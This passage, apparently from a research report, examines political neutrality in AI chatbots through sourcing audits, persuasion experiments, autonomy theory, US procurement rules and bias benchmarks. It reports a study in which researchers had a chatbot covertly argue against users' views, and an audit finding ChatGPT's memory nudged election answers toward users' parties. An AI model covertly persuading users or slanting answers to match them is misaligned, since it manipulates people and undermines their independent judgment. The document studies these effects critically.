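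A month later, NPR similarly found that ChatGPT cited a network of sites of unknown origin aimed at key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. A second site was also entirely about him and ran opinion articles urging people to vote for him. An answer that cited both sites would have two sources but give a voter only one side of the race.

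Counting sources therefore rewards anyone who sets up more websites. A better measure would count independent owners, but NPR could not find out who ran these sites, so a chatbot may not be able to either. The chatbot could at least tell the reader that every story on a site is about one candidate.

Whether such results show a failing of chatbots depends on what they are compared with. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, and the chatbots passed on false narratives less often. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine therefore did not make these sources more common, but it may make them harder to spot, since a reader of a smooth summary has less reason to check where each sentence came from.

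### A market of differing models

If no single answer can include every view, perhaps the available models together can. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) call this "neutrality through diversity" in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. Each system may have a slant, as a newspaper may, and users compare several or choose the one that suits them. The proposal draws on Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 argument that the best test of an idea is whether it wins acceptance in competition with others.

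The OvertonScore data give some idea of what a market could add. The best single model has a coverage of 0.42, which rises to 0.69 if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models represented it. A person who read all eight answers would meet many more views, but would still miss almost a third.

Fisher and colleagues express the standard as a formula. If Mᵢ(x) is the answer of model i to question x, a market is neutral when the variance of the answers exceeds some threshold k:

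Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k

But variance is a poor measure of range. Suppose we score answers about abortion from −1 (no limits) to +1 (a total ban). A market with two models at −1 and two at +1 has a variance of 1. A market with models at −1, −⅓, +⅓ and +1 has a variance of only 0.56, although it offers four positions instead of two. Under a high threshold, the polarized market would pass and the more varied one would fail. The formula also leaves out how many people use each model, so a market could pass even if nearly everyone used the same one.

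The proposal also requires users to know each model's slant, which companies rarely disclose. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social issues. The models must differ in slant too, but in 2025 most leaned liberal. A wider range might include systems that spread misinformation, and people might find contradictory answers confusing.

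The most serious objection is that people may pick the model that agrees with them. Fisher and colleagues themselves cite studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their views. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) predicted that AI would split along partisan lines as companies tried to satisfy customers in conservative and liberal states. If every opponent of abortion uses a conservative chatbot and every supporter uses a liberal one, each user gets only their own side's views from their chatbot, even though the market offers both.

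People may not sort themselves this way. Including the other side's view lowers approval of an answer only slightly on average, and in Hall's data readers of all parties rated unslanted answers higher than slanted ones. Many people also get news elsewhere. In a Pew survey from February 2026, only 13% of US adults said they used chatbots for news, so a chatbot that presents few views need not limit the range a person meets. But people who care most about politics may be the most willing to switch, and an average rating after one answer cannot predict what they will do over years.

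Even if neutrality of this kind worked, it would not be a standard for a model's behaviour, because no company can satisfy it alone and it doesn't tell a model how to answer a question about abortion. It does give regulators a reason to prevent monopolies and require disclosure. A market with this kind of neutrality could also include the few widely trusted models that Stray and colleagues want.

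### Which views count, and where to stop

Someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include in a single answer. Sorensen's definition accepts a view if it has either evidence or popular support, so it admits popular falsehoods. If a fifth of the public believed that abortion causes breast cancer, the claim would qualify despite the studies that found no link. Requiring evidence as well would exclude it, but evidence cannot determine which moral positions to include. A company could apply the evidence test to factual claims and the popularity test to moral ones. It would then need a popularity cutoff, and a position with 4% support would be included if the cutoff were 3% but excluded if it were 5%.

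The cutoff also depends on whose opinions the company surveys. A total ban on abortion has far more supporters in some countries than in others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests letting the set of viewpoints vary between groups instead of assuming one set that everybody accepts. That is more honest about disagreement, but the range a user meets would then depend on the group the company assigns them to. A Polish user and a Swedish user could get different lists for the same question.

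More diversity is not always better, even for people who value it, because each added view leaves less room to explain the others. If a 200-word answer is divided equally, three views get about 67 words each, but nineteen get only about ten. Nineteen is the most views that Poole-Dayan and colleagues' program found on any political question. Ten words are too few to make a case for or against abortion. Stray and colleagues point out that the OvertonScore does not account for this loss of detail.

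A second measure can supply part of the missing limit. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support or regard as defensible. If people support five positions on abortion, an answer that presents all five and three invented ones has a coverage of 5/5 and a validity of 5/8. An answer that presents only four of the five has a coverage of 4/5 and a validity of 4/4. Using both scores penalizes invented positions, but it does not limit how finely a company may divide real ones, since a twelve-week cutoff for abortion and a thirteen-week cutoff can both have supporters.

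The purposes of diversity described by Helberger and colleagues lead to different points at which an answer can stop adding views. If diversity serves individual choice, the answer can stop when the user has heard enough. If diversity serves debate, the answer should stop once it has covered the arguments that people on each side would need to respond to. If diversity is meant to challenge dominant views, no fixed number of views is enough, because the list has to change as opinion changes.

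### Whether meeting other views helps

Advocates of diversity for the sake of debate expect people who meet opposing views to become better informed, less polarized and more tolerant. Experiments on social media only partly support this. In 2018 Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans on Twitter to spend a month following an automated account that shared messages from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats became slightly more liberal, although the Democrats' shift could have been due to chance. Ro'ee Levy (2021) offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets that leaned left or right. Those who received news from the opposing side felt less hostile towards the other party, but their political opinions did not measurably change.

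During the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to show more than 23,000 Facebook users about a third less content from like-minded sources. After three months, they found no measurable effect on polarization. Small changes to a feed evidently do little to long-held opinions. The tone of the material may matter as much as its politics. Bail's participants saw messages from politicians and activists, many written to rally their own side.

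A chatbot describes the opposing case in a calmer voice and in reply to the user's own question, so its users may not show the backlash found in Bail's study or the goodwill found in Levy's. A company that defends diverse answers by saying they reduce polarization needs to test that claim in an experiment with its own users, run for months and with a comparison group. If its defence is that people should know which positions exist, it needs only to check that users know more of them afterwards.

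## User autonomy: leaving the judgment to the person

A chatbot can set out every position on abortion fairly, and a voter can still skip to the end and ask which candidate to choose. Balance and exposure diversity don't settle what the chatbot should do then. That is a matter for the fourth criterion, respect for user autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulative or distorting outside forces. A company that promises to respect it could mean any of these:

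- Compliance means doing what the user asks.
- Consent means avoiding influence that the user has not agreed to.
- Reflection means strengthening the user's capacity to examine reasons, including reasons against what they already think.

### One voter, three answers

Suppose a voter called Ana asks a chatbot, "Given what you know about me, whom should I vote for?" Her Senate race is between Reed, who would ban abortion and cut taxes, and Cole, who would keep abortion legal and subsidize childcare. The chatbot has stored from earlier conversations that Ana goes to Mass every week and struggles to pay for childcare. She has never told it what she thinks about abortion.

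On the compliance reading, the chatbot should name Reed or Cole. Ana is an adult who asked a clear question, and a lecture about deciding for herself would replace her idea of good citizenship with the company's. But her request doesn't determine which name to give. Her churchgoing might point to Reed, though many American Catholics support legal abortion, and her bills might point to Cole. The chatbot has to weigh these facts, and if it does so without telling her how, it makes the political judgment for her.

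On the consent reading, the chatbot may still name a candidate as long as it explains how it chose. Ana agreed to advice based on the information it has about her, but she may not have expected it to guess her view on abortion from her religion. The chatbot should therefore list the facts behind its advice, label its guesses so that Ana can correct any wrong ones, and describe Reed and Cole as it would to anyone else.

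On the reflection reading, the chatbot would first ask Ana how much abortion matters to her compared with childcare, and what she would give up by voting for each candidate. It would not name a candidate until she had answered, and might never name one. She might find this useful for a Senate race and maddening for the twentieth contest on her ballot. But someone who lets a chatbot choose at every election may end up unable to explain any of their votes, even though it did what they asked each time.

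The consent reading also needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. By this test, an argument for Cole that Ana can inspect and reject is acceptable even if it persuades her. A selective answer is harder to classify because, even if every sentence is true and Ana can check each one, she can't inspect what the chatbot left out.

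### How far open argument moves people

Several experiments have measured what happens when a model openly argues for a side. In a 2025 Nature study by Hause Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations raised support for the model's candidate by around 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in roughly six minutes. That is about four times the average effect of the advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

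In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. Voters presumably had firmer views on Trump than on psychedelics. If so, chatbots have the most influence over low-profile contests, where people are also most likely to ask them for help.

Participants in the Nature study knew that the model would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so the consent reading gives little reason to object to the persuasion itself. It does give reason to object to false claims, since a person who agrees to hear a case for Trump has not agreed to hear false ones. Lin and colleagues checked thousands of the models' statements and found that most were accurate, but that models arguing for right-leaning candidates, including Trump, made substantially more inaccurate claims.

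In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, models raised agreement by about 13 points, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and professional canvassers by 6.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A model raised donations by 21 pence on average, and canvassers raised them by less than 7 pence.

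Much of this influence faded. When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They found no lasting effect on donations after four and a half months. A single conversation in January would therefore have little effect on a vote in November, but one on the weekend before the election could matter much more.

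The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it made only about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt lied to (0.05). This weakens the idea that open persuasion is safe because people can inspect the reasons. Ana could check 37 claims about Reed and Cole, but she is unlikely to do so during a 15-minute conversation.

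People may also examine a model's arguments less closely than a person's. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which every participant chatted with a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people apparently see no point in arguing with something they think has a fixed position. One of the topics was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may argue back more about a political topic such as abortion.

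The reflection reading is hard to apply because good reflection requires information, and models persuade by supplying a lot of it. The preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with a model lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, and finds no evidence that the model could raise it. A less confident voter may have thought harder about the other side, or may have been unable to keep up with the model's arguments, and a confidence score doesn't show which. A company could instead ask users a week later to give the best argument for each candidate and the reasons for their own choice.

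### Hidden persuasion over eight weeks

Hidden persuasion is the plainest breach of the consent reading. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well it works. They built their own chatbot app and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the app for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

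1. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only where it fitted naturally, for instance in a conversation about jobs.
2. The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
3. The single-conversation group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

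Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a ballot on the proposal, stealth persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could be zero.

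One reason for the weak effect is that the chatbot seldom found an opening. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. Two in five participants never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. But rarity is only part of the explanation. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of meeting at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share estimates the effect on the people who met an argument because of their assignment:

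0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings saw 2.4 times as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

A hidden campaign on abortion would have even fewer chances to influence users, because the topic came up in only 0.04% of conversations on the app. At that rate, a user who had ten conversations a week would discuss abortion about once every five years.

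A smaller experiment on the same app is closer to Ana's situation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or weighed its pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The initial effect was about five times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Someone who asks whether abortion should be legal has likewise chosen the topic without agreeing to a slanted answer. Views on abortion are probably harder to move than views on social media. Even so, slanted answers to people's political questions look like a bigger danger than political remarks dropped into conversations about something else.

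Some participants noticed the hidden persuasion. On a five-point scale, the stealth group rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher than the control group did on whether it was trying to persuade them, and 0.14 points lower on whether they would keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that the risk of losing customers makes such campaigns costly for companies. The stealth group did not use the app measurably less during the experiment, but this is weak evidence of how real customers would react, because participants were paid for at least ten conversations a week.

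A determined company might also achieve more, because it could train a model to be more persuasive, whereas the researchers kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. But they chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to change easily, so a hidden campaign on a more familiar issue might have less effect.

On the consent reading, hidden persuasion is wrong even if its effect is small, just as a landlord who secretly reads a tenant's letters wrongs her even if he never acts on what he learns. But a company that worries mainly about swaying elections has to do more than ban hidden persuasion, since open persuasion was ten times as powerful in this experiment.

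### What memory did to election answers

A chatbot can also slant its answers towards a user without anyone planning it. ChatGPT's memory feature uses past conversations to tailor later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a Princeton audit of 160 American ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November, the last days before the midterms.

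Participants installed a browser extension that sent the researchers' questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One was about whom to support in the Texas Senate race, given that the user's main concern was the cost of living. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

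ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question and setting stay the same, so the researchers asked each question twice in each setting. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers without memory did. Memory therefore changes the slant, but this comparison doesn't show in which direction. In a second comparison, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, towards the user's own party.

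An answer can move towards the user's party without becoming more partisan. One Republican in Ohio, who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs, got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, so by the judges' scale memory had removed a Democratic slant. A Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. Both shifts are many times larger than the average.

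The judges found that only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on. McQue reported for NPR on the day before the election that chatbots were recommending candidates. Both accounts can be true, since the Princeton audit covered one chatbot and a fixed set of questions. If its figures are typical of ChatGPT, a ban on telling people how to vote would rule out very few answers and leave the average drift unchanged. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and suspect that the drift comes from what the answers emphasize.

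The users had stated a priority but had not asked ChatGPT to consider their past conversations. On the compliance reading, it is unclear whether they got what they wanted. The objection is firmer on the consent reading, because a user who sees only the finished answer can't tell what memory contributed to it. On the reflection reading, the problem is that users got slightly more of what they probably already thought. None of these objections assumes that every user should get the same answer.

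The effects are small, and the researchers warn that their analysis is preliminary and the numbers may change. The sample was also small, and people willing to install a research extension may not be typical users. The judges were models, one of them made by the company whose chatbot they were judging. A constant lean in a judge would largely cancel out when answers with and without memory are compared, but errors that depend on how an answer is written would not. The audit may also understate personalization, since ChatGPT can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. And because it measured answers rather than opinions, it cannot show whether anyone voted differently.

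### Whether autonomy is a neutral value

A company that leaves the choice to Ana because it respects her autonomy is relying on a value. Raz, whose doubts about neutrality came up earlier, thought autonomy was part of a good life. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. They need adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and lives there with enough food, but can decide little more than when to eat and sleep. Nobody gives the man orders, but he is not autonomous because he has too few options.

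Raz's theory is an awkward foundation for a neutral chatbot. He thinks that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, and that governments may therefore encourage good options and discourage bad ones. Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that this joins liberalism to perfectionism, the view that the state should promote the good of its subjects. A chatbot built on the same theory could argue against a ban on abortion, or against legal abortion, as long as its makers had good reason to think that option bad and it did not manipulate users.

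Others deny that autonomy deserves such a high place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that autonomy's status as a basic value in the Western tradition is a modern development. Some feminists have resisted it because it seemed to glorify independence from other people. According to the review essay *Liberalism and pluralism*, the political theorist David Johnston objected to Raz that some people do not want to be personally autonomous.

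William Galston, who worked in the Clinton White House, makes a related objection from within liberalism. He is a value pluralist, which Green, in *Liberal Pluralism*, explains as someone who thinks values cannot all be reduced to one or completely ranked. The review *After Autonomy* reports that he therefore denies that any single way of life is the one worth choosing, even one built around choosing for oneself. According to The Christian Century, he contrasts Enlightenment liberalism, which values freedom as the condition for individual achievement, with an older liberalism that grew out of the wars after the Reformation. The older kind values mutual toleration, mainly because it stops citizens from killing one another. Galston prefers it, and it leaves room for communities that are neither liberal nor democratic internally.

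This matters when Ana changes her question to "Which candidate is closer to my bishop's teaching on abortion?" On the compliance reading, the chatbot compares the candidates' positions with that teaching. The consent reading also allows this, as long as the comparison is honest. On the reflection reading, the chatbot might ask whether she agrees with her bishop, and so treat her deference as a weakness to correct. If opponents of abortion rely on religious authority more often than supporters do, a chatbot that routinely questions such authority will also put more pressure on opponents.

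A company can reply that it takes no position on the best way to live and is only limiting its own role. A court interpreter may think the defendant should plead guilty, but she translates his plea of not guilty faithfully. She doesn't need a theory of the good life to do this, because deciding the plea is not her job. Similarly, Ana may owe obedience to her bishop or take advice from her mother, but she has given neither OpenAI nor Anthropic authority over her vote. Secretly steering her would interfere with her deference to the bishop, just as it would with a sceptic's independence. This reply depends only on Galston's toleration, not on Raz's ideal of self-authorship.

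The argument that the speaker's role is limited is a good defence of the consent reading. It also supports the compliance reading up to a point, since an interpreter follows instructions but does not choose the plea, even if the defendant asks her to. It gives little support to the reflection reading, because training people to examine their beliefs goes well beyond limiting the speaker's role. A company could offer such help to users who ask for it, but their consent would then be the justification.

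Even this limited version contains a moral judgment, that a company has no right to quietly steer voters even to prevent serious harm. Someone who believes that abortion kills children might say that a company able to save lives this way ought to do it, and a supporter of legal abortion could say the same about protecting women. Both have a practical reason to accept the rule, since neither can be sure which side the company would steer towards. Many people who disagree about abortion could therefore accept it, but someone who expected to control the model would have less reason to agree.

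The rule also does not settle whose judgment the company should respect. Suppose a sixteen-year-old in a strict religious community asks a chatbot for the best arguments on each side of the abortion debate. Her parents believe that they and their church should guide her on such questions. An honest and complete answer respects her judgment and may weaken their authority, while a refusal does the reverse.

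## Choices a neutrality test must make before it can score anything

Anyone who tests a model for political neutrality first has to decide which questions are contested, which sides each question has, what score means "no bias", who grades the answers, and which language to use. Two careful testers can choose differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

### Contested or settled

A contested question is one on which a standard tells the model to present several positions instead of one answer. A model can err by creating false balance or false consensus, and the grading instructions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) list both as forms of bias. False balance favours a fringe view by treating it as one side of an open debate, as when a model gives the discredited link between abortion and breast cancer equal standing with the evidence against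 it. False consensus favours a disputed view by presenting it as generally accepted, as when a model answers "Should abortion be legal?" by claiming that reasonable people all agree it should.

To spot these errors, a grader needs a list of which questions are open. Suppose a model answers 30 of a test's 100 questions plainly and sets out several positions on the other 70. If the grader regards exactly those 30 as settled, the model has made no errors. A grader who regards only 20 of the 30 as settled would find ten cases of false consensus in the same answers, and one who regards all 30 and ten others as settled would find ten cases of false balance.

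The Washington Post's test and the LessWrong retest produced different results partly because the newspaper treated questions built around fringe positions as having two sides worth hearing, and the LessWrong writer did not.

Some testers sort requests by type before they judge the answers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an evaluation with separate categories for factual questions, requests to argue a side, questions with false or insulting premises, and questions about what people should do. A model should argue the side it is asked to argue, correct a false premise without overcorrecting, and give a balanced answer to a "should" question. It may call an issue "nuanced" only if the issue is complicated.

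Sorting requests into categories makes the rules clearer, but many requests fit more than one. "Should abortion be legal, given that it causes breast cancer?" calls for a correction of the cancer claim, followed by a balanced answer. "Is a fetus a person?" is worded like a factual question, but most of the disagreement about it is moral. A tester will expect one answer if they classify it as a question of fact and several if they classify it as a question of values.

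In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Andrew Hall, whose work on perceived slant came up earlier, criticises a ChatGPT answer about why the United States and Israel bombed Iran for relying entirely on Al Jazeera. He says other answers give so many sides that users may not learn what is actually going on. He wants models to be decisive when the evidence is overwhelming and to present the main claims fairly when it isn't, but he doesn't say how strong evidence must be to count as overwhelming. Hall advises Forum AI, which builds tests of this kind.

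### The US federal rules

Vendors to the US government have a financial interest in where that line falls. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully. They must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
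- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The order gives three examples of behaviour it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, in its images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first is a factual error, the second is an asymmetric refusal, and the third is a moral verdict. The two principles don't conflict in the first example, since an accurate picture of a Viking is also a neutral one.

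The principles can conflict when the evidence on a politically charged question favours one side. The order's description of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, which truth-seeking already forbids, but it also includes using concepts that researchers study, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose someone asks an agency's chatbot whether employers discriminate against applicants with names common among Black Americans. Many field experiments have found that such applicants get fewer replies, and truth-seeking requires the model to report this. A vendor who fears that an official will read the answer as promoting the concept of systemic racism has a reason to create false balance by adding a weak counterargument.

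The two principles can be reconciled by applying truth-seeking to factual questions and neutrality to the rest. The order's wording allows this, because plainly stating what studies found does not manipulate anything. But the order does not rank the principles or specify who decides whether a question is factual. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Merve Hickok similarly objects that the budget office's later guidance leaves unclear how the office expects a model to determine whether an analysis is accurate.

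The neutrality principle is also weaker than its name suggests. Its rule for developers covers only judgments they build in intentionally, which makes it closer to Rawls's neutrality of aim than to neutrality of effect. The rule also exempts judgments that users can readily see, a condition vendors can meet by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. A company might therefore comply with the rule for developers while selling a partisan model, such as one it has openly instructed to favour one side of the abortion debate.

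In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum repeats both principles but omits "such as DEI", leaving "ideological dogmas" without an example. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, for which OMB suggests pairs of political prompts.

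The memorandum sets no passing score and gives no method for deciding which questions are contested. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation, and under the order the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Agencies are turning these principles into contract terms. In August 2026, Will reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to a draft from the General Services Administration, including to its "unbiased AI principles" (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The agency issued its terms ahead of formal rulemaking, according to Will (*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026), with an effective date of 19 October, according to Robles (*GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026).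 Later that month, the Pentagon gave its buyers guidance on the two principles, according to Harper (*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

Months before the order, a commentary in City Journal warned that mandating neutrality would be fraught because groups with different core values cannot agree on what a fair perspective is. It also predicted that at least half the country would be sceptical of any attempt by the administration to do so. An administration of either party would face that scepticism if its officials decided which answers were dogma.

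### Which sides there are

Many tests cover only two sides. *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news reporting, currently checks only for a US left or right slant. Its designers plan to add other divisions, such as Western versus non-Western perspectives. Until they do, a model could pass while favouring Western governments in every answer about foreign policy.

A tester who compares only two sides still has to choose how to word them. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write for and against positions on 14 topics, in 16 languages. Their grader, a Google model, judged 14.5% of 12,318 mirrored pairs to be uneven. In the uneven pairs, it judged the supporting answer better 11.5 times as often as the opposing one. It rated at least 82% of pairs even-handed on each of eleven topics, but only 60–75% on gender, immigration and climate change.

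Part of this gap may come from how the researchers worded the two sides. Two of the five sentence patterns they used to build requests produce odd opposites. On gender, these patterns produce requests for arguments supporting and opposing "gender equality". Few politicians call themselves opponents of gender equality, so this pairs a mainstream position with a fringe one. On climate, the requests are for arguments supporting and opposing "climate change", although people who want strict climate policies oppose climate change. A pair about raising or lowering fuel taxes would have been a closer match and might have produced a smaller gap.

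Wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the same patterns ask for arguments against democracy, which was among the eleven more even-handed topics. The direction of the gap also needs careful interpretation, since "supporting" means supporting whatever phrase the researchers chose. If they had used "border enforcement" instead of "migration flows", the supporting side on immigration would have been the conservative one.

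### What counts as zero

A score needs a point that means "no bias". In the evaluation that OpenAI published in October 2025, this is 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged on either side. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looked for five kinds of bias in ChatGPT's answers:

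- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- declining a political request without a valid reason

Among the older models, o3 scored up to 0.138 and GPT-4o up to 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, but even these did not score zero, which the company attributes to strict grading instructions.

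A model that matched OpenAI's reference answers would therefore still appear slightly biased. The choice of zero point also affects how large an improvement looks. Suppose an old model scores 0.10, a new one 0.07 and the reference answers 0.05. The new model has 30% less bias when measured from zero. Its excess over the reference answers, however, falls by 60%, from 0.05 to 0.02. Neither figure shows whether the remaining bias leans left or right, because the scale measures only the amount of bias.

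A test also needs a midpoint for its prompts, so that the liberal and conservative versions are equally charged. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did. One of the liberal prompts accuses conservatives of using "family values" as cover for stripping women of basic rights. Its conservative counterpart asks why so many young women are brainwashed into thinking of children as a curse. If the first is more heated than the second, the difference in the answers may come from the prompts. The finding that charged questions are harder for models is less doubtful, since Stray and colleagues also found that models did significantly worse on them.

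OpenAI separately estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. A company that wants to reassure people will prefer the first figure, but the second matters more to someone who mainly asks about abortion.

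### Is the political middle neutral?

A test can also set its zero point at the middle of a country's politics. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on a study done before Sweden's election of 13 September 2026. The university says the models' answers benefited no single party and usually fell in the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok's.

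In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 policy proposals from online voter guides, added ten of their own, and combined them with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces. They asked six models for a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version of each text, which produced 148,302 responses. A seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each response on a scale from purely in favour of the proposal to purely against it.

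To compare models with parties, the researchers put both on a scale from −2 (completely against a proposal) to +2 (completely for it). They used only the neutral requests and calculated the average distance between each model and each party over the 97 proposals. These are the results for three of the models, with the parties ordered roughly from left to right:

| Party | Claude | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
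| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was almost as close to the Moderates. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. No model was very close to any party, since the smallest distance in the study was 1.45.

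These distances are a poor measure of neutrality. The voter guides gave parties no neutral option, so every party position is −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text on every proposal would always score 0. Its distance from a party would be 1 where the party agreed or disagreed, and 2 where the party completely agreed or completely disagreed, so the "closest" party would be the one with the mildest answers, whether left, centre or right. This matters most for GPT, which gave mainly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

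As with readers' slant ratings, an average can hide one-sided texts. Grok wrote 11 texts purely in favour of Sweden introducing a third legal gender and 20 purely against it, yet its average score was a mild −0.46.

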